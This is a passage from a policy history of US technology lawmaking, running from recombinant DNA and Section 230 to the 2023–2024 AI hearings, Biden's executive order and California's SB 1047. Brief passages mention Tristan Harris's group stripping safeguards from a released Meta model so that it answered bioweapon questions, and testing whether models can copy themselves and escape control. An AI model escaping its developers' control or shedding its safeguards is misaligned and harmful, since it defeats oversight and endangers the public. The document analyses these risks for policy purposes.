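### Did self-regulation work, or was the danger small?

One reading of this history is that the scientists regulated themselves well enough to make a law unnecessary. Cook-Deegan found no known violations of the voluntary pause and only two of the guidelines that followed. In the second, in 1980, the physician Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants early, so violating the guidelines could bring real penalties. The first violation, in San Francisco, is weaker evidence for self-regulation. The laboratory's head discussed it with the NIH's deputy director soon after it happened, but the public heard nothing until a reporter found out six months later.

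The other reading is that the danger was much smaller than the scientists had feared. In three decades of research, nobody accidentally created an epidemic germ. The NIH loosened its rules repeatedly from 1979, and by 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organizers of Asilomar, wanted to make them voluntary. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, defends the original caution in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk, and that the rules delayed the research by two or three years at most.

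There was probably no disaster because the danger was smaller than feared. If the laboratory strain could not cause an epidemic, the guidelines cannot have prevented one. But self-regulation helps explain why there was no law, because it gave Congress a reason to wait while the case for acting weakened. Had there been no guidelines in early 1977, Congress might well have passed a strict law based on estimates that many experts abandoned within months. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technique's already visible benefits were another reason. By 1978 researchers had used it to make human insulin.

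A warning was enough to get two bills out of committee before anyone had been harmed, which gives some support to the claim that lawmakers respond to dangers they can foresee. But their interest depended on the experts, and it faded when the experts changed their minds. The NIH's rules worked mainly because most of the laboratories needed federal grants. Frontier AI developers do not need them, so this case does not show that they could regulate themselves in the same way.

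### Cloning, nanotechnology and genetic discrimination

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, Dolly. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which President Bill Clinton had asked for advice, concluded that using the method to create a child would be premature and would expose the child to unacceptable risks. Hardly anyone in Congress disputed this, but members disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for research, for example as a source of stem cells.

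The House voted to ban human cloning, both for research and to produce babies, by 265 to 162 in 2001 and by 241 to 155 in 2003. In the Senate, Sam Brownback proposed a similar ban, while Dianne Feinstein and Orrin Hatch proposed one that covered only cloning to produce babies. Neither side had the 60 votes needed to end debate. In 2007 the House rejected a ban limited to cloning to produce babies, by 213 to 204. There is still no federal statute against cloning a human being, because each side preferred no law to one that decided the research question against it.

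Congress did restrict embryo research through spending bills. Since 1996 it has attached a paragraph to the annual NIH spending bill that forbids the agency to fund research in which embryos are created or destroyed. In December 2015 it used a spending bill to stop the FDA from considering applications to make inheritable changes to human genes. Spivak and colleagues complain that this cut short a national debate. Congress acted here before any harm had occurred, by adding a few lines to a must-pass bill. But a ban on spending applies only to research that the government pays for. Congress's technology office warned in 1988 that by refusing to fund research on in vitro fertilization, the government had given up its most direct means of influencing it.

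Congress funded nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the molecular scale, without regulating it. Some technologists had warned about tiny machines that could copy themselves out of control, and toxicologists worried about people inhaling very small particles. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 authorized about $3.7 billion over four years. It required research into ethical and environmental concerns, and a National Academies study that was to cover self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. It set no mandatory safety standards for companies. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, which is much easier to get for a bill that imposes no costs on industry.

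The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is the best example of a binding law against a harm that had mostly not happened yet. It forbids health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Representative Louise Slaughter, a Democrat, introduced the first version in 1995. Few cases of such discrimination had been documented, though one railroad had secretly tested its workers' blood. Supporters argued that fear alone was keeping people away from useful genetic tests. Business groups replied that the bill would invite lawsuits over a problem that barely existed.

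The Senate passed versions of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act by 95 to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, but the Republican leaders of the House never called a vote. After Democrats won the House, it passed there in 2007 by 420 to 3. Senator Tom Coburn then held it up until the sponsors agreed to limit employers' exposure to lawsuits. The final votes in 2008 were 95 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. The law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Almost nobody in Congress would vote against the bill, yet it took some 13 years to pass, partly because House leaders and then one senator could hold it up. Support among members is therefore a poor guide to how soon a bill will become law.

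### Online pornography and Section 230

Congress acted much faster on internet pornography, which senators could see for themselves. In June 1995 Senator James Exon, a Democrat, brought a binder of pornographic pictures printed from the internet to the Senate and invited his colleagues to look through it. The Senate then voted 84 to 16 to make it a crime to expose minors to indecent material online.

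Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, thought this was the wrong approach. They were responding to a New York court ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Cox and Wyden proposed that online services should generally not be liable for what their users post and should be free to remove offensive material. The House approved their proposal by 420 to 4.

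Negotiators put both the indecency provisions and the liability shield, known as Section 230, into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a huge bill that the telephone and cable industries badly wanted. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions for violating the right to free speech. Section 230 survived. Courts read it broadly, and Congress did not narrow it significantly until 2018.

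Exon's binder supports the claim that a concrete demonstration moves lawmakers, at least on a subject where few of them want to be seen voting no. But the rule it helped pass did not last. Section 230, the part of the package that remained, protected the industry and overrides state laws that conflict with it. An AI law with weak safety rules and strong preemption could have a similar result if a court struck down the safety rules but left the preemption in place.

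### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the executive branch or industry for advice on new technology. Six senators and six representatives governed it, half from each party. When a committee asked for a study, the staff consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups. The report usually explained the consequences of several options for Congress without recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports.

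Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. The office cost about $22 million a year, which made it an easy target for cuts. Critics said its reports took too long, often more than a year, and repeated work that others were doing. Some conservatives also resented its skeptical reports on missile defense in the 1980s. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, led an effort to save it, but Congress stopped its funding and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so lawmakers could bring it back just by funding it.

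People still disagree about whether Congress now knows too little to regulate a technology in advance. Those who want the office back say that members depend on lobbyists and companies for technical advice, and that this is worst when a technology is new and few outsiders understand it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Opponents answer that Congress has other advisers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, set up a larger technology team in 2019, and a review by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing agencies rather than reopening the office.

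The recombinant DNA bills suggest that more information would not have been enough. The Congressional Research Service had produced a 119-page report on genetic engineering by 1972, and in 1977 a single House subcommittee held 12 days of hearings, with a printed record of 1,293 pages. Congress still passed nothing. But a good technology office might have helped choose the experts. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines had not consulted specialists in infectious disease, who better understood how unlikely an epidemic was. An office used to consulting several kinds of expert might have learned this before the bills were written. For AI, such advice could just as easily show that a danger is larger than the developers think.

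## 2001 to 2025: security and child safety as grounds for agreement

Republicans and Democrats in Congress moved much further apart in the decades after the Office of Technology Assessment closed, but nearly all of them still voted together on a few dangers. The first five measures in the table, which concern terrorism, a foreign rival or sexual exploitation, became law. The last two also had large majorities but did not become law.

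| Measure | What prompted it | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | Attacks of September 11, 2001: nearly 3,000 deaths | 357–66 | 98–1 | Law after 45 days |
| Bioterrorism act | Anthrax letters, autumn 2001: five deaths | 425–1 | 98–0 | Law in June 2002 |
| Sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 | Advertisements for trafficked children on Backpage | 388–25 | 97–2 | Law in April 2018 |
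| TikTok law | Chinese ownership of a popular app | 360–58 | 79–18, with foreign aid | Law in April 2024 |
| Take It Down Act | Fake nude images of teenagers | 409–2 | Unanimous consent | Law in May 2025 |
| Privacy bill of 2022 | Years of data scandals | 53–2 in committee only | No vote | Lapsed |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Leaked Facebook research, teenage suicides | No vote in 2024; 267–117 for a weaker text in 2026 | 91–3 in 2024 | Not law by December 2026 |

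### September 11 and the anthrax letters

The Patriot Act let investigators use a single order to wiretap a suspect who switched phones, and made it easier for intelligence agents and prosecutors to share information. It also tightened the rules on money laundering and let the government detain immigrants it suspected of terrorism.

The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more restrained version, which let people sue officials who leaked information from a wiretap. IEEE Spectrum reported that House leaders replaced it at the last minute with a text almost identical to the Senate's. The main difference was a sunset clause, which makes a law or part of it expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. Russ Feingold, a Democrat, cast the only vote against the Senate version after failing to amend it. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Legislation* (2001) notes that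 the final act kept a variant of the sunset clause. The House debated that final text for one hour, according to a ProPublica timeline.

A week after the September 11 attacks, someone began mailing anthrax spores to news organizations and then to two senators. The attack was small compared with what bioterrorism experts had imagined, but it strained the public health system, according to the Congressional Research Service. The resulting law devoted $4.6 billion to vaccine stockpiles, food inspections and the security of water systems, as CBS News' *Senate Passes Bioterrorism Bill* reported. It also tightened controls on deadly pathogens, one of its main provisions according to CIDRAP News' *Congress approves wide-ranging bioterrorism preparedness bill* (2002). Laboratories now had to register if they possessed certain pathogens, whereas the earlier rules had mostly covered shipping them.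 Edward Kennedy, whose bill to license recombinant DNA laboratories had failed in 1977, helped write the law.

The bioterrorism act is probably the closest precedent for a law on catastrophic AI risk. After a small attack, Congress regulated private and university laboratories because a much larger one was conceivable. But the attack came weeks after September 11 and reached the Senate's offices, and the bill offered companies something in return. BioWorld reported that it eased some rules for firms handling deadly agents, and that the biotechnology industry's trade association was proud of several provisions. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an American scientist at an Army laboratory, so the rules suited a domestic attacker as well as the foreign terrorist that members had pictured.

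### Sex trafficking, TikTok and deepfakes

Backpage was a classified advertising website that traffickers used to sell sex with minors. Victims sued, but courts dismissed their cases because of the liability shield in Section 230. In August 2017 a Sacramento judge dismissed some criminal charges for the same reason and wrote that the shield would hold until Congress changed it, according to Senator Young's office (2018).

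In 2018 Congress passed a bill that let victims and state prosecutors pursue websites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. King & Spalding's *Senate Approves Online Human Trafficking Bill To Amend Section 230* traces the bill to an 18-month Senate investigation led by a Republican, Rob Portman, and a Democrat, Claire McCaskill. Yvonne Ambrose, whose daughter Desiree Robinson had been a trafficking victim, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2017.

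Technology companies fought the bill for months (Neidig, 2018, *Senate passes controversial online sex trafficking bill*). An amendment in November 2017 clarified the bill's intent and broadened its support, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune and Nelson Statements on Passage*. The Internet Association, a trade group that included Google and Facebook, endorsed the bill. Ann Wagner, the House sponsor, had long before secured a promise from Republican leaders to move trafficking bills, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported.

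The TikTok law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or lose access to American app stores. Members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or change what the app showed them. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 in March 2024, after a classified briefing. The House passed it within a week, but the Senate hesitated. House leaders then gave ByteDance more time to sell and added the bill to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which the Senate was eager to pass.

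The government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The TikTok case therefore suggests that Congress can act on a danger before any demonstrated harm, provided that members distrust whoever might cause it. The law also shows how much a binding rule depends on the president to enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it. A joint venture with mostly American owners took over the business a year after the deadline.

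The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, campaigned for the law after a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it, and Melania Trump lobbied for it. Meta and other large platforms supported it. Civil liberties groups warned that companies would delete lawful images to meet the deadline. As of August 2026, the act was the only AI bill that the current Congress had passed, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

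### Privacy and the Kids Online Safety Act

A comprehensive privacy law would set general rules for what data businesses may collect about people and how they may use it. The 2022 bill came closest to passing. Three of the four senior members of Congress responsible for the subject backed it, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it almost unanimously. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, then declined to bring it to the floor because California's leaders objected that it would displace part of their state's privacy law (Kerry 2026, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*).

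The 2024 version failed for nearly the opposite reason. A technology lobbyist told Roll Call that House Republican leaders disliked it because it did not supersede state laws and let individuals sue (*Privacy bill markup canceled amid multi-front opposition*, 2024). The sponsor, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, had also dropped a civil rights provision to win over Republicans, which cost her Democratic support. Committee staff canceled the markup two minutes before it was due to start, according to Axios (2024).

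Kerry calls preemption and private lawsuits "endgame" issues. Lawmakers have many model clauses for both, but choosing among the clauses is a political decision, so negotiators leave it until last. He thinks a privacy law requires states to give up some power in return for strong federal protections. That bargain gets harder to strike as more states pass laws they want to keep. National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026) counts 24 state privacy laws. StateScoop (2026) reported that House Republicans wrote a bill on their own in 2026, with broad preemption and no private lawsuits, and that members split along party lines at a June hearing on it. The same dispute arose in 2025 over a proposed freeze on state AI laws.

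The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) had even more support in Congress. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked company research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the bill the next year. Its "duty of care" would require platforms to use reasonable care in their design to prevent listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders, suicide and sexual exploitation. In 2024 the Senate combined KOSA with a children's privacy bill (The Washington Times, 2026), and only three senators voted against the combined bill.

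House Republican leaders let the bill lapse that year. They worried that it would lead platforms to remove conservative posts, according to Feiner, a reporter at The Verge. Critics on the left also worried about other content. Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* quotes the group Fight for the Future, which fears that Trump's Federal Trade Commission would use such bills against information on abortion and LGBTQ issues. Both groups objected to the breadth of the duty, because a platform could most easily show that it had taken care by removing anything controversial.

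In June 2026 the House passed its own package, which includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. The full House had never before voted on children's online safety, according to The Next Web's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected the package the same day in a statement from Senator Blackburn's office (2026), saying it would preserve the status quo. A Senate committee approved their version in August. On September 30 Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and only Senator Rand Paul objected.

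State governments got further by suing. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle with a group of states for up to about $17 billion and to limit how minors use its platforms, though a court still has to approve the settlement. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to pass the Senate's bill, which would leave stronger state laws in place. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* describes their letter, in which they pointed out that a settlement with one company does not bind the rest of the industry.

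### What separates the laws from the failures

Supporters of all five laws could point to an enemy or a victim, but so could supporters of KOSA, which parents whose children had died spent years lobbying for in person. Sympathy for victims seems to be enough to win a lopsided vote in one chamber but not to get a bill enacted.

Scope explains more about why some bills passed and others did not. The trafficking exception covered one kind of crime, the Take It Down Act covered one kind of image, and the TikTok law was aimed at one company. A privacy law would reach nearly every business in the country. KOSA covers fewer companies, but it is unclear exactly what "reasonable care" would require of them, so people with quite different fears can all oppose it. The Patriot Act was very broad and still passed easily, which suggests that scope matters less after an attack that kills thousands.

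Congress also rarely imposed heavy burdens on a large American industry. The Patriot Act mainly expanded the government's own powers, and the bioterrorism act mainly spent public money. ByteDance was foreign, and its American competitors stood to gain from its troubles. By the time the trafficking and Take It Down bills passed, the major platforms had accepted them. Yet X and Apple also endorsed KOSA after its Senate sponsors made changes.

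House leaders were the last obstacle to the privacy bill in 2022 and to both its successor and KOSA in 2024. Their reasons usually came from part of their own party or from their home state, so their refusal is not a separate cause. Seven cases are too few to say how much each factor matters.

A bill like the FRONTIER Act would be easier to pass because it would apply to only a few developers, but those developers are among the richest companies in the country. Fear of a foreign adversary can hurt such a bill, because opponents can argue that rules on American developers would help China. The same fear helps win support for chip export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House wanted these controls in the 2026 defense bill.

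### Research on bipartisan lawmaking

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted 267 important laws that passed between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed nearly as many of them per two-year term under divided government (about 12) as when one party held both chambers and the presidency (about 13). Sarah Binder, another political scientist, objected that Mayhew had not considered how much Congress left undone. She measured the share of issues on the national agenda that Congress failed to address and found that it was larger when the parties were further apart.

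James Curry and Frances Lee examined 254 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2016. The majority got nothing on 49 percent of them and most of what it wanted on 20 percent. Only ten of those successes came against a majority of the other party in both chambers and without the support of any of that party's top leaders. According to the Niskanen Center, roughly 90 percent of laws pass the House with majorities of both parties in favor.

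That last number covers only bills that became law, and bills without support from both parties are much less likely to do so. It does not mean that Congress agrees on most things. The data also end before several large tax and spending laws passed on nearly party-line votes through budget reconciliation, though that process is largely unavailable for safety rules. Still, the findings suggest that a Democratic majority will need Republican votes for an AI safety law even if every Democrat wants one.

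Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) offers a way to work out whose votes decide whether a bill passes. Suppose the 100 senators stand in a line, from the one who wants the least regulation of AI to the one who wants the most. A bill to tighten the rules picks up votes from the strict end first, so to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, it must win over the 41st senator in the line. If the president vetoes the bill, an override takes 67 votes, so the bill must win over the 34th. These two senators are the pivotal voters. If the one whose vote is needed prefers the existing law to the bill, the bill fails, however strongly the senators at the strict end feel.

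If all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported an AI safety bill, it would need the fourth most willing Republican to overcome a filibuster and the eleventh to override a veto. Under this model, a demonstration that alarms only Democrats would not change the outcome, which depends on whether those Republicans prefer the bill to the present law.

Krehbiel's model assumes that senators compare a bill only with existing law, but they sometimes consider other things. Weeks before the 2026 midterms, a bill to protect households from the energy costs of data centers passed the House by 417 to 3 and then fell three votes short in the Senate. Most Democrats voted no because the bill only required state regulators to consider new standards, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Under the model, a senator who wants strict rules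 should prefer weak rules to none. But a weak law can reduce the pressure for a stronger one, and this bill would also have given a Republican in a close race something to campaign on.

### Do laws made in a crisis overreach?

People who argue that frightened legislatures go too far usually cite the Patriot Act. Its Section 215 let the FBI obtain secret court orders for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The National Security Agency later used it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the orders. Even the act's House sponsor, Jim Sensenbrenner, said that Congress had never intended to allow such collection, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. A federal privacy board found no terrorism investigation in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

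Having a careful bill ready before a crisis can help Congress avoid this, but mainly if the bill's opponents have had a chance to criticize it in detail. The bioterrorism act is a reasonable example of careful preparation. It built on programs that Congress had created in 2000, and lawmakers worked on it for months, although some microbiologists complained that the new rules led laboratories to destroy useful collections. But parts of the Patriot Act were also ready beforehand. The Justice Department had sought some of its powers for years, and Congress had turned several of them down.

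The trafficking law followed a long investigation, so haste does not explain its limited results. Three years after it passed, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had used it once, partly because older laws already worked. Federal agents had seized Backpage days before the president signed the law. After both events, the GAO found, the market broke up and many sites moved abroad. Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230* (2021) quotes a speech from before the bill passed, in which Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230 and was by then a senator, warned that it would be ineffective and have harmful side effects. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reported that critics also blamed the law for endangering sex workers and chilling speech.

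The other reply is the sunset clause. In the final Senate debate, one supporter of the Patriot Act said that Congress might have to revisit it once the crisis had passed or the sunset had expired (Congressional Record, 2001). The clause covered 16 provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two, including Section 215. When Section 215 was due to expire again in 2015, Congress renewed it only on condition that the bulk collection of phone records end, and in 2020 Congress let it lapse. The expiry date gave critics leverage, but they could not use it well until they learned from a leak what to object to. The clause also did not cover a provision that made it easier for the FBI to demand phone and financial records without a judge's approval. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had repeatedly misused that power.

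A sunset clause would probably make an AI safety law easier to pass, because members who doubt the danger could vote for it as an experiment. But veto points, which normally protect existing law, would then make it harder to keep. To extend the rules past the expiry date, supporters would have to get them through every stage again, perhaps after years in which nothing had gone wrong, and AI companies would only need to block the renewal.

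## 2023 and 2024: hearings on AI without a law

By 2023 many members of Congress regretted having left social media companies alone for so long, and they wanted to act earlier on AI. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had made the technology famous within weeks. Over the next two years members of both parties held dozens of hearings and briefings, and most speakers favored rules of some kind. But they worried about different dangers and wanted different rules, and no event forced them to choose.

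### Altman asks for a license

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice, which software had cloned from his speeches.

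Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness for specific rules. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape. Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's. Lindsey Graham, another Republican, liked the idea of an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress." Montgomery did not; IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI and existing agencies to enforce the rules.

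Altman then told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for models much more powerful than existing ones, and that these might take a long while to arrive. Congress would therefore have had to create a regulator for products that did not exist. The senators spent most of the hearing on problems they could already see, including election misinformation, songwriters' copyrights, privacy and the decline of local newspapers. Blumenthal said his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He also warned that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down.

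### What lawmakers knew about the danger

Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the eminent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories made it news around the world, but it contained no evidence and proposed no rules. Other eminent researchers, notably Yann LeCun of Meta, thought the fear was baseless. A year later, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, still found no consensus on how to manage such risks.

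The early tests of dangerous capabilities were mostly reassuring or ambiguous:

- In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that chatbots could supply some of the steps toward a biological weapon, with gaps, and might fill in the gaps within two or three years.
- In January 2024 the research organization RAND reported an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.
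- OpenAI ran a similar experiment with 100 biologists and biology students. Those who had GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference could have been due to chance.
- In April 2024 researchers at the University of Illinois had GPT-4 attack 15 known software flaws. It exploited 13 of them when it had the published description of the flaw, but only one without it.

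A 2024 paper from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, drew on an earlier test of software for discovering medicines. A company ran the test at the request of a Swiss government laboratory and showed that the software could propose toxic chemicals instead. The software was small and specialized, so rules on the largest general-purpose models would not have covered it.

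These results don't show what later models could do. But senators who doubted the danger had fair grounds to do so at the time, because the alarming claims were mostly forecasts and there had been no major incident. The best-known misuse of the period was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million under existing law, which gave some support to IBM's view that existing agencies could cope.

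### A licensing framework and nine closed forums

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a plan for a law. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), copied in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit the companies, and people harmed by AI could sue.

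The framework also covered deepfakes, exports to China, children, and the liability shield in Section 230. This breadth probably made it harder to turn into a bill, since each subject involved more committees and more companies whose interests were at stake. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but no licensing bill followed in that Congress. He and Hawley did introduce a narrow bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected.

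Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, thought senators needed to learn about AI before writing laws on it. He, another Democrat and two Republicans held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" in the fall of 2023. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate group's roadmap is call to action on AI innovation* (2024) reports that more than 150 experts took part. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government had a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Hawley stayed away because he objected to the companies briefing senators in private.

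Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, also gave that forum something close to a capability demonstration. He said his group had cheaply stripped the safeguards from a model that Meta gave away, and the model had then answered questions about making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that people could find the same information on the internet. Senators had no good way to tell who was right. The experiments that might have helped them came months later and did not test Harris's claim.

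The forums led to a 31-page "roadmap" in May 2024. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, according to Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024). It left the choices on safety to the committees. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* called it "light on calls for specific regulations," and the law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024), thought a comprehensive law remained unlikely in that Congress. In July the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to establish the government's new AI Safety Institute in law, but the institute's tests would have stayed voluntary, and the bill never reached the floor.

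Schumer controlled the Senate's agenda, and he chose to start with a year of education. When he handed AI to the committees, the election was less than six months away. A faster start would have given them more time to find out what they could agree on, though it might still not have produced a law, because Republicans held the House and the forums had not settled what the law should say.

### Biden's executive order

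While Congress deliberated, Biden issued an executive order on October 30, 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Any company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of its safety tests, and how it protected the model from theft. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

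These duties were compulsory, but a company whose tests went badly only had to report the results, and the order gave nobody the power to stop a release. Probably no model on the market had reached the main threshold when Biden signed the order. Many Republicans thought he was stretching a law about wartime production to cover ordinary commerce, and their 2024 party platform promised to repeal the order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

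The administration relied on promises for the rest. In July 2023, seven companies pledged at the White House to test their models before release. By 2024, sixteen companies had said they would write frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes. In these frameworks, a company commits to specific safeguards if its model turns out to have a specific capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The promises gave Congress a reason to delay legislation, as the recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s had.

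### A proposal limited to extreme risks

In April 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, in a proposal that left out jobs, copyright and elections. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and only models above the main threshold in Biden's order. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) gives the steps:

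1. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report big purchases.
2. A developer would notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft.
3. Before release, the developer would need a license. A low-risk model could go to everyone, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

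The senators did not say who would issue the licenses but offered four options: a committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Their joint statement, the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described a future danger, weapons that advanced AI "could one day" help people develop.

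The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes building superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, thought the proposal was too narrow. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that a system its developers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even if its users meant well. The senators kept to weapons and cyberattacks, but the FRONTIER Act of 2026 also lists a model's escape from control.

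The group took eight months to turn the framework into a bill. In the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), it settled on a safety review office in the Commerce Department, which would design an evaluation for developers and review models before release. Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, fifteen days before the Congress ended and he retired. AIP, a physics organization, lists no further action on its tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024).

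### California's SB 1047

California's legislature got much further. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and to costly modified versions of them. Developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan, publish a version of it and follow it;
- be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control;
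- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm," meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks;
- hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The state attorney general could have sued violators, and the bill protected employees who reported dangers.

Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported the bill. Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. One of their main arguments was that a developer cannot know what strangers will do with a model that anyone can download and change, so the fear of lawsuits would stop companies from releasing such models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, warned that universities and small firms depend on them. Wiener answered that the duty of care covered only very large harms, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying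 a model would become responsible for the result.

OpenAI also opposed the bill, although the bill was less strict than what Altman had proposed in Washington, since it required no license. The company argued that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government. Wiener said he agreed, but that Congress had not acted. Eight California Democrats in the U.S. House, including Anna Eshoo, a member of the House's AI task force, asked the governor to veto the bill. Anthropic at first wanted changes. In August, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

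The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes 30 to 9. These legislators had seen the same inconclusive evidence as Congress, so the state of the evidence does not fully explain why Congress passed no law. Unlike the U.S. Senate, California's legislature has no filibuster, and Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers.

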